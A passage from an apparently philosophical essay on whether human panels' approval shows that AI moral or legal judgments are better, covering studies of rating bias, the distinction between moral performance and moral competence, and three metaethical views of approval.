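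The effects on opinion also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. People forget good arguments too, so the fading doesn't prove that these were bad. But a panel that still preferred the same opinions months later, after hearing objections to them, would be better evidence than one that gave its verdict straight after reading.

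Style could also raise ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above humans'. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to GPT-4's writing style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having GPT-4 copy Appiah's style, but people could still rate a mistaken answer highly because it sounds right.

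Approval can also depend on how advice is labelled. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people who believed that advice came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who believed that the same advice came from a moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 out of 6 when it included an argument). Since the words were identical, the advice can't really have been more plausible. But these ratings come only from people who followed the advice. They also saw ChatGPT as less of a moral authority, so perhaps only those who found its advice especially plausible were willing to follow it.

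GPT-4o's advice could have received the same ratings if it had been persuasive but no better than Appiah's. None of this proves that it was worse, since clear, well-organised advice is more useful to someone in distress, and good reasons ought to persuade people.

### Acceptable answers and relevant reasons

One response is to ask what a model's answers depend on instead of whether people like them. In a roadmap published in *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that to speak of AI's "moral expertise" is to presume a capacity for which no tests exist.

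The distinction resembles the one Tasioulas draws between complying with a law and merely conforming to it, but the main reason given for it in the *Nature* paper is practical: competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep giving acceptable answers in large numbers of new cases. A model that has only learned what people like to hear may do well at answering letters to a newspaper but badly at deciding who gets a kidney.

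They describe three obstacles to testing for competence:

- **Imitation.** A model may reproduce moral reasoning it met in training, which they call the facsimile problem. Testers therefore need unfamiliar cases, including some designed to tempt the model into a wrong answer.
- **Many considerations at once.** Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and it is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Testers should change details of both kinds and see which ones alter the answer.
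- **Pluralism.** Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so a single answer key won't suit a model that people use everywhere.

Approval can also mislead because a model's answer may depend on the form of the question. The roadmap cites research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short reply. A panel that saw only one version might approve of the answer without knowing that the other version would have reversed it.

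Such tests still depend partly on approval, because someone has to decide which considerations are relevant. Almost everyone agrees about surprise parties and Mondays, but formalists and realists disagree about whether a defendant's likeability should affect an appeal, so they would mark the same judge differently. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people. That avoids choosing whose judgement counts, but a model could pass and still be badly wrong, as with Helzner's test of coherence.

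The evidence on competence is mixed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that several models did worse than people at picking out morally relevant features hidden among irrelevant detail. This matters for ratings of advice columns because a letter to a newspaper has usually been edited down to the relevant details, while a problem someone brings to a chatbot has not. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, add that existing tests give too much weight to a model's verdicts.

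Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They re-examined a test in which philosophers had listed what a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Three leading models' free-form answers had satisfied only about 70% of these criteria, by weight. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write their own lists of criteria, these covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. They argue that the original scores underrated the models, because an essay naturally leaves out points its author knows about.

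They are probably right that the comparison was unfair. But four much smaller models, whose free-form answers scored below 60%, captured 81% to 86%, almost as much as the leading models. A test on which weak and strong models do about equally well can't measure much of the difference between them. Listing what might matter is also easier than judging what matters most, as the checklists for medical management showed. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a list demonstrates knowledge and that organising it into a reasonable answer takes further skill.

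### What approval means on three views of "better"

Suppose a well-run panel prefers an AI's rulings to human judges' rulings 60% of the time. Whether that makes the AI's rulings better depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that people who want to use AI to improve human morality assume that moral expertise exists and that machines could have it, and that nobody has properly examined this assumption in light of metaethical debates. The panel's 60% means quite different things under three metaethical views.

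**Realists** think that some decisions are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, approval is at most evidence that a decision is better, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people approve of good decisions than of bad ones. In the table's hypothetical example, a program rules correctly in exactly half of its cases and presents those rulings to three panels.

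| Panel | Approves correct rulings | Approves wrong rulings | Approves overall | Chance that an approved ruling is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Easily impressed | 80% | 60% | 70% | 57% |
| Easily impressed, with a more persuasive program | 95% | 85% | 90% | 53% |

The program's approval rises from 50% to 90% while its accuracy stays the same, and each approval becomes weaker evidence that a ruling is correct.

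A critic might call such comparisons pointless, because if nobody can observe which rulings are correct, nobody can fill in the middle columns. Realists can reply that they are confident about some cases. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to convict a man whom the court knows to be innocent, so researchers could include a few persuasive opinions for plainly bad results and count how many the panel approves. Volokh does something close to this with questions of fact. The method works less well for hard cases, since a panel that rejects obvious injustices may still miss subtle ones.

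**Ideal-observer theorists** think that a decision is better if a suitably informed and impartial judge would approve of it more. Such a judge knows all the relevant non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how the decision affects each person, and favours nobody. On this view, the judge's approval makes the decision better and isn't just evidence that it is. Real people's approval matters only as far as they resemble that judge, and an online volunteer who skims a letter for 30 seconds doesn't resemble one closely.

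Although nobody is an ideal judge, surveys can still provide evidence of what one would prefer, because researchers can observe how people's preferences change as they come closer to the ideal. If the AI's lead grows as the panel gets more time, more facts and the best objections to each ruling, that is a reason to believe an ideal judge would prefer the AI, and if the lead shrinks, that is a reason to doubt it. Meincke and colleagues found no clear trend across their three groups, from laypeople to experts, but they had too few experts to reveal one.

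This view also raises a problem for blind tests. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked some of them in advance whether they would want advice from a human expert or an AI, and 72.6% chose the human. Among people who read both answers with labels, 53.2% preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3% among those who read them without labels. If the source is irrelevant, hiding it makes people more impartial, and the unlabelled result is the better guide. But someone who agrees with Tasioulas that it matters who answers for a decision will say that hiding the source deprives people of a relevant fact. The two sides disagree about whether an ideal judge, who would know the source, would care about it. A blind test can't settle that disagreement, because the people voting don't know the source.

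Ideal judges might also disagree with one another. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a single ethicist. She rated how strongly each option in a case engaged four duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and said which option was right. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only predict what its trainer would say. If fully informed and impartial judges would still disagree, as ethicists do, an ideal-observer theorist may have to say that neither decision is better, or that each is better relative to some judges.

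**Expressivists** think that someone who calls a decision better is mainly expressing an attitude towards it, such as a preference for deciding that way, and not describing a fact about it. Hare's view that "good" commends is similar. If expressivists are right, a survey can show that 60% of a panel favour the AI's rulings, but reporting that result isn't the same as judging the rulings better. A minister who reads the survey still has to decide whether to share the panel's attitude.

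Expressivists usually hold that some attitudes are more correct than others, so the comparison still has a point. Many attitudes rest on factual beliefs, and a panel member who admires a ruling because it follows an earlier case should change her mind if the earlier case doesn't exist. People also have attitudes about how to form attitudes. Most of us don't want flattery, fatigue or a flood of unchecked claims to decide what we favour, so we have our own reasons to discount approval produced in those ways. An expressivist can also say that a cruel ruling would be bad even if everybody approved of it, because she is condemning the ruling in that imagined case too. So she has as much reason as a realist to ask how a panel came to approve of a ruling, and she can treat the answer as a reason for or against sharing its approval.
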